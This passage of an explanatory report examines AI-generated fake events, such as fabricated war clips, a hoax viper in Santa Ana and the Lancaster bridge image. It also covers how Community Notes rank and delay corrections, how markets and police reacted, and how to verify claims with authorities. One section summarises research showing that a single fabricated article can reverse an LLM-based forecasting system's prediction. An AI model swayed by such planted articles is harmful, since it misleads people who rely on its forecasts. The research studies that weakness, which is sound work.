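If q is 10%, a fake must earn more than nine days' normal income to be worth the risk. For an account that usually gets two million views a day, a fake that adds another two million earns only one day's income, so it isn't worth the risk. For an account that usually gets 20,000 views a day, the same fake earns about 100 days' income, which is more than the penalty even if X is certain to catch it, provided that X still pays out for the fake itself. The threat of permanent removal makes a second offence riskier, but less so for someone with 31 accounts. The rule should therefore deter established accounts more than new ones.

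The available evidence suggests Bier's announcement did not stop the fakes. About a week later, Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that the feeds he monitored were still flooded with AI content about the war. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel that came from an account eligible for payment and had more views than the announcement. Bier personally asked the account that posted the Burj Khalifa video to label it as AI-made, but the account ignored him and the video stayed up.

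None of this shows how many fakes there would have been without the rule. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had suspended from payments. A proper test, which X is best placed to run, would compare the number of unlabelled war videos from paid and unpaid accounts before and after 3 March. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, called the rule a reasonable countermeasure but doubted that X could enforce it both accurately and thoroughly, because users can strip a file's metadata and visible Community Notes are relatively rare.

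### A hospital and a car crash

Most people who fabricate an event will never reach as many people as the Burj Khalifa clip did, and a small audience is enough for some of them. On 31 October 2026 a resident of Linhe, a district of the city of Bayannur in Inner Mongolia, photographed a local hospital from home. The resident used an AI editing tool on a phone to make the building appear to be on fire, then posted the picture on a short-video platform, where several people shared it and commented. The Beijing News (2026) reports that the police found there had been no fire, quickly identified the resident, surnamed Niu, and opened a case the next day. Niu admitted making the picture to attract attention and for amusement.

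A fake like this is harder to spot than the Pentagon picture, which showed a building that doesn't exist. The hospital was real, so a neighbour could have recognised it, and the location would have matched a map or an older photograph. But a small number of people can immediately check whether a hospital is on fire, and most of them work inside the building.

In the second case the event was real. On 22 August 2026 a car travelling the wrong way on the A66 near Middlesbrough, England, hit a police vehicle and killed two officers. Tributes on social media soon included fake AI-generated portraits of the two men. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026), published two days after the crash, reported that Cleveland Police had confirmed to the charity that the pictures were AI-generated and showed neither officer. The faces also didn't match the photographs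 the force had released, and the graphic carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools.

Full Fact does not say who made the portraits or why. Someone might have wanted a picture for a tribute and found none, or someone running a page that depends on engagement might have wanted a post about the story. Whoever shared the graphic may have meant well. People wanted to see the men's faces before the official photographs had reached everyone, and the portraits met that demand. Brookings describes the same problem in war, when the public wants information faster than reliable sources can supply it.

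### How a Community Note comes to be shown

X's main way of correcting posts in public is Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021. Meta began replacing its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system in 2025, and TikTok added one alongside its fact-checkers. A note on X goes through these steps:

1. A volunteer, known as a contributor, writes a short correction to a post, normally with a link to a source. Since September 2025 approved AI programs can also propose notes.
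2. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it.
3. Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. An algorithm looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. A note effectively needs about ten ratings before it can pass.
5. If it passes, everyone on X sees it under the post. If raters reject it, or never agree, it stays hidden.

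The fourth step separates Community Notes from an ordinary vote. The published algorithm assigns numbers to every rater and every note so as to predict each rating as closely as possible:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Here μ is the average over all ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u tends to be. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program estimates from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, the rater tends to like that kind of note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note only if i_n is high enough. The program penalises large values, and i_n more heavily than f_n, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever viewpoint can explain them.

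Suppose ten people all rate a note as helpful, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for each of them. The other two terms, i_n and f_u × f_n, must then add up to 0.7 for the predicted rating to reach 1. If all ten raters have f_u = 1, then i_n + f_n must be 0.7. Because the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy, the solution with the smallest total penalty is f_n ≈ 0.58 and i_n ≈ 0.12. If five raters have f_u = 1 and five have f_u = −1, then i_n + f_n and i_n − f_n must both be 0.7, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.7. X would show only the second note, even though all ten raters found each note helpful.

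This protects the system from a faction that wants to flood its opponents' posts with notes, but it also makes contested notes slow or impossible to publish. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, an ISD study, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined the 25 most-voted-on proposed notes about the 2024 US elections and judged 11 of them accurate and necessary. X had published only two of those 11. During a war, supporters of the two sides may disagree about a fake strike for the same reasons that they disagree about the war.

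A note can also disappear. CJR, a journalism review based at Columbia University, describes a note that reached helpful status about three hours after a false post. The post's author asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and a day later it was no longer visible. De la Fuente and colleagues saw a note about Hurricane Milton disappear within an hour of a similar appeal.

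AI programs now write about half of the Community Notes shown on X. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's engineers report similar numbers for June. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. People still rate the notes. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

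The Community Writer reads only lists of posts that users have asked about, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. On the longest list, half of the posts were more than three hours old when they were added, though a tenth were added within nine minutes. On the shortest list, which contains the posts with the most requests, the median age was ten hours. The program searches for evidence and may decline to write a note if it can't find adequate sources. That is sensible, but it limits what the program can do about a fabricated event in the first minutes. On the morning of the Pentagon picture, a note writer would have had no official statement to link to for roughly the first twenty minutes.

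### How late the notes arrive

Most notes are never published. Fortune (2025) reported a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas in which more than 90% went unpublished. According to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), 87.9% of some 30,000 notes on health posts never collected enough votes for a verdict. Many of the hidden notes are duplicates, opinions or plainly bad, so these percentages don't mean that 90% of falsehoods go uncorrected. The share of false posts with a visible note is a better measure. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 widely seen false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, which had over 111 million views in total, and found that only 10% had a visible note. Among 50 false posts about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had one.

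When a note does appear, it usually comes many hours after the post. De la Fuente and colleagues measured a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its visible note in data from March 2024 to March 2025, and 46 hours for the hurricane posts. For the health posts, the median time to the first proposed note was 10.4 hours, and rating took another 7.2 hours. The Digital Democracy Institute reports a much longer delay for 2025, 14 days, but that is an average, which a few notes that go live months late can raise a great deal while hardly changing the median.

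A visible note does reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, used posts from 2023 and estimated that reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared, compared with what would have happened without one. Over the whole life of the post, however, the reduction was only 11.6%. The gap between the two figures indicates how late the notes were. If s is the share of reposts still to come when the note appears, then

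s × 46.1% = 11.6%

so s is about 25%. Roughly three quarters of the sharing had already happened.

This lets us estimate the effect of a faster note. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a median delay of 14.3 hours for notes from late 2022 and 2023, around the time of Slaughter's data. If the rate of reposting falls by a constant percentage each hour, and a quarter of reposts are still to come after 14.3 hours, the rate halves about every seven hours. The table applies that decline to several delays.

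| Note appears after | Source of the delay | Reposts still to come | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | hypothetical | 91% | 42% |
| 7.2 hours | rating alone, health posts | 50% | 23% |
| 14.3 hours | median, 2022–2023 | 25% | 12% |
| 15.6 hours | median, 2024–2025 | 22% | 10% |
| 46 hours | median, hurricane posts | 1% | 0.5% |

These numbers are rough. Real posts probably spread faster at first and have a longer tail, so the figures for early notes are likely too high and the one for 46 hours too low. The second row is the relevant one for AI writers. If a program could write every note instantly, the 7.2 hours of rating would remain, but the cut in reposts would about double, to 23%. The data on these delays wholly or mostly predate the AI writers, and notes may well be faster now. Miller and colleagues found that the Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts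 where both it and someone else had proposed one.

News events unfold in less time than any of the delays in the lower four rows. A note added 15.6 hours after Walter Bloomberg's false tweet about the Pentagon would have appeared at 1:42 the next morning, long after share prices had recovered. The three leading fakes of June 2025 together drew 100 million views in about a week, an average of about 200,000 an hour each. A note on X also doesn't appear on copies of the clip on TikTok, where many of those views came from.

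Crises may slow Community Notes further. A company with its own moderators can assign them to posts about a war or a hurricane, but X depends on whichever volunteers choose to take part. According to Brookings, the share of notes that raters found helpful has fallen over time, while the share of notes about AI has risen. Brookings also doubts that volunteers have the tools or training to judge AI content reliably.

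The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with a visible note than posts whose note stayed hidden. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable difference in how much misleading material people went on to post after a visible note. It compared the users behind about 29,000 misleading posts that had visible notes with the users behind a similar number of matched posts whose notes were never shown. For each uncorrected post, it started counting after the same delay as for the matched post. Someone who posts fakes for a living loses little from a note that arrives after most of the views, unless the note also stops the payments, as X's March rule intends.

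Users usually dispute misleading posts on X in replies well before anyone proposes a Community Note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the median time to the first disputing reply was six minutes, against 9.7 hours for the first proposed note, and that the reply came first in 99.4% of cases. Replies have no rating system, so readers have to pick out the accurate ones from the jokes and mistakes. They are still useful as a warning, since posts that later received a visible note had a median of 15.5 disputing replies by the time a note was typically first proposed, compared with four for posts that nobody proposed a note for.

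## What people, markets and emergency services did in response

Replies and Community Notes show that some viewers doubted a fake. It is harder to find out what the rest did, and journalists often write "panic" without knowing. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, an AI image of the Hollywood sign on fire spread on social media. It "created panic" even with "Hollywood" spelled wrong, according to the photo caption in NHPR's *LA's wildfires prompted a rash of fake images. Here's why* (2025). A 404 Media reporter was more exact in *People Think AI Images of Hollywood Sign Burning Are Real*, writing that several people had shared a video of the burning sign with shock and heartbreak. Real fires were destroying neighbourhoods that week, so people already had good reason to be upset, and sharing the video doesn't mean they left home because of it.

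Responses to a fabricated event fall into four kinds: alarm online, calls to the police, flight, and financial loss. Exchanges record every trade and police forces log calls, but online alarm is visible only when people post, and nobody records flight unless many people run at once. The evidence is therefore strongest for financial loss and weakest for flight, the response most associated with the word "panic".

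Sociologists use the word "panic" more narrowly than newspapers do. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), Enrico Quarantelli defined it as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people disregard both reason and one another. A reporter may use the word for a worried neighbourhood, so a reporter and a sociologist can agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was a panic.

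### The snake in Santa Ana

On Monday 28 September 2026, police in Santa Ana, California, received a report, with a photograph, of a Gaboon viper in a tree in a residential neighbourhood. The Gaboon viper is a large African snake that rarely bites people, but its bite can kill. The police issued a public alert and searched the area with professional snake handlers, who found nothing. On Tuesday detectives spoke again to the man who had reported the snake. He admitted that the report was false and the photograph was AI-generated, according to MyNewsLA's *Report of Venomous Snake on the Loose in Santa Ana was Bogus* (2026).

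The police said that people had suspected AI from the beginning, but that officers still had to investigate. There was a good reason for suspicion. Experts noted that the species normally stays on the ground, as KABC's *Man Who Faked Venomous Snake Story Could Face Arrest* (2026) reported. But a search can be sensible even when the photograph is probably fake. It is worth doing if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the snake is real, L is the harm that a search would prevent and C is the cost of searching. Suppose the search costs $20,000 in staff time, and a loose viper would have a one in ten chance of killing someone, a loss that the city values at $10 million. Then L is $1 million, and the search is worthwhile whenever p is above 2%. An officer who was 90% sure that the picture was fake would still send out the snake handlers. The figures are invented, but they show why a hoaxer doesn't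 need to convince the police, only to leave them with a small doubt.

The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the story under the headline *AI image of deadly snake sent Santa Ana into panic* (2026). The two local reports describe a search, a public alert, and a police statement about "unnecessary fear, confusion, and concern", but they don't mention anyone fleeing or being hurt. The burden they identify fell on the police, who complained of wasted resources. The man could face a misdemeanour charge and, if convicted, up to a year in jail.

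In *Gaboon viper* (2026), the Korea Daily passed on the police warning and told residents not to approach the snake. The item went online at 4:54 p.m. on Tuesday, about twelve minutes after MyNewsLA had reported that the snake did not exist.

A similar case in Sacramento County, involving AI-edited pictures of a mountain lion, suggests that such reports are still a small part of wildlife officials' work. In *'It's fake.' AI-edited images cause real concern over mountain lion*, Peter Tira, a spokesman for California's wildlife department, told Stewart that fabricated reports often cause fear and waste public money. But he had not noticed an increase in them, and said his department had periodically received various false reports.

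### The Cat in the Hat

The Cat in the Hat is a Dr. Seuss children's book character who wears a tall striped hat. In the week of 17 August 2026, a man in County Wexford, Ireland, posted on social media that his child had seen a man dressed as the character "with a scary face". He said he had told the gardaí, the Irish police, and urged people to lock their doors. A few hours later he posted that the figure had gone past his sister's house. O'Shea (2026), in *"Cat in the Hat" is not hiding out in Co Wexford*, reports that claims of sightings then spread to Tipperary, Wicklow, Limerick and Dublin, mostly with screenshots of Snapchat images and videos as evidence.

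South East Radio's *Gardai Say Cat In The Hat Photos In Wexford Are AI Generated* traces the episode to a question on Reddit from someone who had seen the pictures and asked, "Are these real?" By the morning of Thursday 20 August, the Wexford gardaí had checked the images and announced that they were AI-generated. "The Cat in the Hat was not in your driveway while you were out," they wrote, adding that he was not hiding in the nearby village of Curracloe.

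The rumour also reached Britain, where South Yorkshire Police denied that anyone had spotted a "killer Cat in the Hat". Much of the detail about Britain comes from El-Balad's *TikTok Cat In The Hat fake videos draw police warnings* (2026), which seems to repackage other outlets' reporting, so it deserves some caution. It describes a mixture of AI images, genuine footage of people in costume and captions written as warnings. One account posted real footage of a person dancing in the costume, with a caption telling the people of Kent to lock their doors against an invented threat.

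One post with the costume drew 14.6 million views in three weeks, but El-Balad describes the reactions of only two viewers. Skye, 16, watched the videos at a sleepover at three in the morning, became frightened on her friends' driveway and phoned her mother to collect her. She was scared enough to leave, but she kept her self-control. Lily, 14, said she half wanted to meet the costumed figure. These two accounts don't show how other viewers felt.

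In September the joke became more serious in the United States. Miller (2026), in *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' trend targets schools*, reports that some people posted menacing AI versions of the character along with threats against schools and students, and that police arrested several juveniles. Miller also reports that a costumed figure allegedly chased a teenage girl. Tech Times UK's *AI Turned the Cat in the Hat Into a Horror Threat* (2026) describes "widespread panic", but the actions it reports are arrests, charges and extra school security. Unlike the Wexford sightings, a threat against a school is a real event even if the character in the picture is not, so police could no longer respond with a joke and a denial.

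### Calls to the police

The clearest evidence of people acting on a false picture comes from a prank that spread in the autumn of 2025. Pranksters used an AI tool to add a stranger to a photograph of the family home, for example on the sofa, and sent it to a relative with an alarming message. Some relatives called the police. Police1's *'AI homeless man prank'* describes the prank as a cause of panic.

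The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise press coverage of incidents involving AI. Its entry on Ireland, *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025), lists news stories about people who reported burglaries that were not happening. Other entries cover false emergency calls in the US and UK (*AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings*, 2025) and a police call-out in China (*AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China*, 2025). The entries give no totals for the calls, and several draw on some of the same news stories, so they show that such calls were made but not how many.

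In Oak Harbor, Washington, high school students sent such images to their families as a joke, and someone alerted the police. The local station KIRO 7 reported that officers responded quickly, the school day continued as normal, and nobody faced criminal charges.

Most of the measurable harm from local fakes comes from careful people responding responsibly. A parent who sees a fake picture of a stranger in the living room and calls the police is doing what the police would want if the picture were real, but the call takes up time that officers might have needed for a real burglary. Rail staff also bore the burden of a fake when they halted trains at Lancaster in England over a picture of a damaged bridge.

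### The hacked Associated Press account

Financial markets reacted faster than police forces, and their reaction is easier to measure. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured the president. US shares fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes and recovered about as quickly. D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation*, put the temporary loss at $130 billion. That is plausible, since the companies in the S&P 500 were then worth roughly $14 trillion, 1% of which is $140 billion.

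The 2013 fall was more than three times as large as the dip of May 2023. A likely reason is that the false report in 2013 came from a news agency's genuine account, while the one in 2023 came from accounts that cited no source. Users retweeted the 2013 report about 4,000 times in less than a minute. Traders also had more to fear from a report that an attack had injured the president than from a report of an explosion near a military building.

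A social media post can move share prices through automated trading. Data companies sell feeds of headlines and posts in a form that computers can process. A trading program scans each item for names and words such as "explosion" and "White House", scores how bad the news is, and sells if the score passes a threshold. It often sells index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, because a single order then covers hundreds of companies. Other programs, called market makers, continuously offer to buy and sell. When they detect a burst of selling, they lower their offers or withdraw them, in case the sellers have new information. With fewer buyers left, each further sale pushes the price down more. The fall also triggers standing orders that some investors have left to sell below a certain price. By this stage, most of the selling programs are reacting to the price and have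 never processed the post.

D'Errico and colleagues use a simple model in which the price depends on the average opinion of all traders:

(1 + r) × p = average opinion − risk premium

Here p is the price of a share, r is the interest rate, and an opinion is what one trader expects the share to be worth in the next period, including dividends. The risk premium is the discount that traders demand for bearing uncertainty. Over a few minutes r is practically zero, and the premium can be left out to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose 100 traders all expect a share to be worth $100, so the price is $100. Twenty of them are programs that react to the headline and cut their estimate to $95. The average becomes

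0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 100 = 99

and the price falls by 1%, although four fifths of traders have not changed their minds.

In the model, traders also move their opinions towards those of traders they trust. If the other 80 move a quarter of the way towards $95, to $98.75, the average drops to $98 and the fall doubles to 2%. When the programs find no second headline and return to $100, the others follow and the price recovers. A minority of programs that react to a false headline, along with some imitation, is therefore enough to cause a fast fall and a fast recovery.

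D'Errico and colleagues argue that a single tweet could not have caused the crash without such indirect effects, and think that automated trading probably contributed. They present the hack as a motivating example, so this is an inference, and trading records would test it better. As in 2023, the losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, including those whose standing orders sold automatically.

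### Programs that forecast from the news

Older programs match words, but newer forecasting systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search for news, read the articles and predict share prices or the outcome of an election. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that a single fabricated article among those a system reads was often enough to reverse its forecast. The fabricated article had about three times the effect of a genuine article in the same position.

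When Zhang and Stadie asked the language models whether an article was fabricated, the models flagged the fake but also nearly half of the genuine news. Filters that removed suspicious articles helped, but they also discarded many true ones. The tests used stored collections of news, so they moved no real prices, and some trading firms may use better safeguards than the ones tested. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that a more capable reader will be harder to fool. A system that gives heavy weight to whatever it finds needs a rule that makes it question a story no other agency has reported, as a human trader can.

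### How many fakes could do harm

Dramatic cases are a poor guide to the typical fake. In October 2026, Full Fact and the University of Westminster published a broader study, in which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 Full Fact checks that mentioned possible AI involvement. The researchers found the checks mainly by searching the charity's website for terms such as "AI" and "artificial", then removed irrelevant results by hand. They rated each claim with a model, developed in an earlier four-year project, that estimates whether a false claim could lead to specific consequences.

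They concluded that 46 of the 112 claims had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm and the other 66 had very little or none. The table lists the reasons for setting aside those 66.

| Why the claim had little or no potential for harm | Claims set aside | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | 95 |
| Its topic was trivial | 19 | 76 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | 52 |
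| Those who believed it lacked the means or motive to act | 6 | 46 |

When a fabricated event did no harm, the most common reason was that people did not believe it. A claim can be widely seen and still be harmless if many commenters are laughing at it, which is one reason view counts are an unreliable measure of damage.

The researchers sorted the possible harms into eight fields, including violent unrest, abuse, scams, damage to health and reduced trust in the police. Some claims had more than one possible outcome, and 39 of the 58 outcomes counted could have affected a large part of society or all of it, for example by changing attitudes to climate policy. Such harms would build up slowly over many posts and would not appear in police logs. They are much harder to prove than an emergency response such as a search for a snake, and the study assessed the potential for them, not whether they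 occurred.

The sample limits what the numbers can support. Full Fact selects claims that seem worth checking, so it probably picks harmful ones more often than harmless ones. The odds of harm in the sample are 46 to 66, or about 0.7. If a harmful claim were five times as likely to be selected as a harmless one, the odds among all AI-related false claims would be

0.7 / 5 = 0.14

which is a share of about 12%, not 41%. The factor of five is a guess, and nobody knows the true one. The sample also covers much more than fabricated events. Politics was a theme in 71 of the 112 claims, often in the form of invented announcements by politicians, and the fact-checkers were certain of AI's role in fewer than a third. The 41% therefore describes what reached Full Fact's desk, and can't be applied to AI fakes in general.

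### What disaster research says about panic

Disaster researchers have looked for panic since the 1950s and have rarely found it. Lee Clarke reviewed the evidence in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people in serious danger usually keep their heads and help those around them. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009), John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher studied survivors' accounts of the 2005 bombings on London's transport system and found far more reports of people helping each other than of selfish behaviour. Since these survivors had been through real explosions, some of them underground and in the dark, a fabricated image seems unlikely to have a stronger effect.

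Research on public warnings finds that people who receive one usually try to confirm it before they act. They ask neighbours, phone relatives, turn on the news and look outside, which researchers call milling. The Reddit user in Wexford who asked whether the pictures were real was milling, and so were many of the people whose posts look like panic when reporters see them all at once. Calling the police can also be a way of checking.

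On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the islands an alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should take shelter, and that it was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Murthy and colleagues (2019), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, examined tweets from that period and found people trying to make sense of the alert, passing it on, looking for confirmation and expressing fear. Many people took shelter. Some drove dangerously fast to reach their families, but this was not the blind flight in Quarantelli's definition of panic. The alert is an unusually strong test of how people respond to false warnings because it came from the government, so more people probably believed it than would believe an anonymous picture.

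The newspapers' reading still has some merit, because false alarms do sometimes make crowds run. In November 2017 shoppers fled Oxford Circus in London after mistaken reports of gunfire, and several were injured in the rush. Quarantelli's own account helps to explain why this happened there and not in Santa Ana. He thought people were most likely to panic when they believed that they were in immediate danger, that their escape route might close, and that nobody would help them. A crowd in a station entrance can believe all three. Most people who watch a fake explosion are far from the place it shows and have time to look for a second source. A fake that reached people inside the building it showed would be more dangerous. Fakes have rarely made people flee, but that is weak evidence about what would happen in such a case.

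The absence of reports that people fled may also be partly due to a lack of reporters. Nobody surveyed Santa Ana residents to find out who had kept children indoors or left town for the night. Fear can also harm people who don't flee, as it did a 16-year-old at three in the morning.

Officials behave differently depending on which of the two readings they accept. Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials who expect the public to panic may withhold information from it. If people mostly look for confirmation, withholding information makes them search longer. In Hawaii, the emergency agency posted on Twitter 13 minutes after the alert that there was no missile threat, but people who relied on their phones' emergency messages waited another 25 minutes for the correction.

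## How an authority establishes whether an event happened

People who see an alarming picture usually try to confirm it. Reporters and worried neighbours can't see the list of emergency calls that Captain Hiner used to get his answer within minutes in Arlington, but they can usually reach someone who can, and asking that person is the quickest way to check.

### Asking someone who would know

The right body to ask is the one whose staff or equipment would have detected the event, which is often not the best-known one. For a damaged railway bridge in Britain, that is Network Rail, which owns the track and bridges, rather than the train operator.

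| Claimed event | Who would know | How they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or explosion in a building | the fire service, or the building's security desk | emergency calls, alarms, crews sent out |
| Damaged railway bridge | the company that runs the track | drivers, cameras, inspectors |
| Street under water | the city's emergency management office | calls, road crews, water gauges |
| Air crash | the airport or air traffic control | radar and radio contact |
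| Earthquake | the national geological survey | seismometers |

*How to fact-check during and after a disaster* (Mercado, 2026), a guide for the American climate news site Grist, advises readers to decide whom they trust before a disaster, and lists the local emergency agency first. Someone who looks for a phone number while frightened is likely to use the first one they find, which may be the one in the post they are trying to check.

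The authority's contact details have to come from somewhere other than the post. The people behind the Louisiana hoax of 2014 ran a page for a news outlet that didn't exist, and they could just as easily have listed a phone number and answered it themselves. Callers can use a number from an old bill, or from a website they found without following a link in the post. They should call a switchboard or a non-emergency line, since a 999 or 911 call about a rumour takes up an operator's time.

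A question to an authority should have a yes or no answer. Someone who has looked at the bridge can answer "Is Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster damaged?" "Can you comment on this picture?" is a poor question because a press officer can tell no more from the picture than anyone else. The question should also name a place and a time, as in "Has there been a fire at the hospital since six this evening?", so that a yes can't refer to last month's fire.

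A reporter's question to an authority should match the size of the claim. On 12 June 2026 a little plaster fell in Jiangpu Road station on Line 18 of the Shanghai metro. The next day a 50-year-old woman surnamed Sun read about it and used an AI tool to make a video in which a large part of the ceiling came down. The police found that she wanted to attract views and put her in administrative detention, according to the Chinese news site Rednet (红网, *警方辟谣上海地铁顶部大面积坠落* (2026), "Police refute large-scale fall of Shanghai metro ceiling"). A reporter who asked the metro only whether something had fallen would have got a truthful yes and might have run the video.

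The caller should also ask how the other person knows. An engineer may have checked, the control room may have received no calls, or the spokesperson may only have seen the same posts as the caller. In the last case the answer adds no evidence, but it can easily become a headline such as "Police aware of reports of explosion".

The last step is to confirm that any written statement comes from the body it names and to check exactly what it covers. Arlington's denial covered explosions and incidents on or near the Pentagon's grounds that morning, so it was not evidence about a fire five miles away. After an earthquake in December 2025, officials in Lancashire said they had no reports of injuries or structural damage, according to Beyond Radio's *Tremor felt across Morecambe Bay after minor earthquake*. That did not rule out a cracked bridge that nobody had yet seen in the dark.

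### How much an answer is worth

The example in the opening section assumed that a fire service denies 80% of false reports and mistakenly denies 1.6% of true ones, which gives its denial a likelihood ratio of 50. Nobody seems to have measured these rates, so whether 50 is reasonable depends on how a mistaken denial could happen.

Suppose a fire is real and the service still denies it. It may have answered before the first emergency call came in, it may have checked the wrong site, or it may be hiding the fire. If the chances of these are 1%, 0.4% and 0.2%, they add up to 1.6%. Now suppose the caller rings a minute after the fire starts, when there is a 15% chance that no call has come in yet. The total rises to 15.6%, and the ratio falls to

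80 / 15.6 ≈ 5

If the caller instead asks later, but asks a factory owner who has a 5% chance of hiding a fire, the total is 6.4% and the ratio is 12.5. Asking what the source checked, and when, guards against the first two errors but does little about the third. Authorities sometimes err or mislead.

A ratio of 50 is therefore reasonable when the source could hardly have missed the event, enough time has passed for reports to arrive, the source has checked the place in question, and it has no strong reason to lie. For a large explosion in a city, ten or fifteen minutes is probably enough, because hundreds of people would phone. Some answers from the same body are much stronger evidence than others. The next table uses invented but plausible percentages and starts from the same 20% chance that the event is real.

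| Answer | Chance of it if nothing happened | Chance of it if the event is real | Ratio against the event | Chance left that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are not aware of any incident" | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7.7% |
| "We have checked our calls and spoken to the site, and there is no fire" | 80% | 1.6% | 50 | 0.5% |
| "I am standing on the bridge and it is intact" | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 0.03% |

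Press offices give the first kind of answer most readily, and readers often take it for the second.

### The Lancaster railway bridge

At 23:23 on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.2 earthquake occurred near the village of Silverdale on the Lancashire coast. The British Geological Survey records that people felt it mainly within about 25 km. Some described a noise like an explosion, and one thought a chimney had fallen onto the roof. The first reports to police were of a loud explosion near the town of Carnforth.

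An hour after the earthquake, a picture spread on social media that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, which carries the main line between London and Glasgow over the River Lune. The bridge is about 13 km from the epicentre, well inside the area where people had felt the shaking, so the earthquake could have damaged it. Hardly anyone was outside at the time to see the bridge.

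*U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers checked that it was safe. The line fully reopened at about 02:00. The stoppage affected 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* describes these trains as delayed, despite its headline. Tony Miles, a railway expert, thought few passengers had noticed, because the trains at that hour were mostly freight and sleepers, and sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time.

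Nearly three weeks later, the rail minister, Lord Hendy, explained the procedure in a written answer to a member of the House of Lords, who had asked what ministers were doing to stop AI-generated images from halting trains. The answer, dated 22 December, is reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). Lord Hendy wrote that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unsolicited and unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its staff have set responses to such reports, which are to warn drivers to proceed with caution, stop trains, and send people to inspect. At the same time they consult drivers, CCTV, structural monitoring systems and digital analytics, so that the line can reopen as soon as any of the checks gives a conclusive answer.

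Lord Hendy described the general method but did not list what each check had shown at Lancaster, and nobody has published how much of the ninety minutes went on getting engineers to the bridge and how much on examining it. Network Rail had good reason to need much longer than Hiner. An explosion near the Pentagon on a Monday morning would have produced emergency calls within a minute or two, so Hiner could already tell from the county's records whether one had happened. A cracked bridge at half past midnight produces no calls, so somebody has to go and look at it.

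A camera might have partly helped. A lit view of the bridge would have shown at once that the masonry had not collapsed and the picture was fake, but not whether an earthquake had opened a crack underneath. Because there had been a real tremor an hour earlier, Network Rail had some reason to inspect the bridge even if the picture was obviously fake.

Naomi Owusu, who runs the live-publishing company Tickaroo, argued that operators need a clear process for checking such pictures before they act, or they will close roads and railways for nothing. Network Rail acted first. At 80 miles an hour a train covers nearly 11 km in five minutes, so even a quick check can take longer than the train needs to reach the bridge. The costs also favour stopping, by the same rule that justified the Santa Ana snake search. Network Rail hasn't published the cost of the Lancaster stoppage. Suppose that it was £50,000,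 and that a train running onto a broken bridge would do £100 million of harm. Then stopping is right whenever the chance of real damage is above

50,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.05%

or one in 2,000. No glance at a picture on a phone could bring the chance below that with any confidence. Owusu's order makes more sense where a wrong guess costs little, as with a road that drivers can see for themselves.

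The operator also receives plenty of genuine reports about its bridges. Network Rail's *Mind the height* (2026) records 1,706 bridge strikes (vehicles hitting railway bridges) in 2025/26, nearly five a day. They caused 185,319 minutes of delay and cost about £13.25 million, an average of 109 minutes and £7,800 each. Staff who got used to dismissing reports of damaged bridges would soon dismiss a genuine report.

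The picture's maker is unknown. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's origin was still unverified and AI was only suspected. The British Transport Police knew of the incident but were not investigating. The engineers did not need this information to give a definite answer about the bridge at two in the morning.

### What an inspection settles and a picture cannot

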